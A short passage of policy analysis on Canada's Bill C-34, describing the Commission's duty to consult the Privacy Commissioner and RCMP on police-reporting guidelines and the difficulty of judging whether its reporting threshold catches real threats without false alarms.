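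Under C-34, the Commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the RCMP before issuing guidelines on police reports, and take equality, privacy and free expression into account. If it rejected one of the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, it would have to give that office its reasons.

The Commission would find it hard to tell whether its reporting threshold was working. Clause 58 would require companies to tell it how many users they reported and in what circumstances, but not what happened after those reports. If the police told the Commission how many reports had uncovered a real danger, it could estimate the share that were false alarms. To find missed threats, someone would also have to check after an attack whether a company had seen warning signs and failed to report them.
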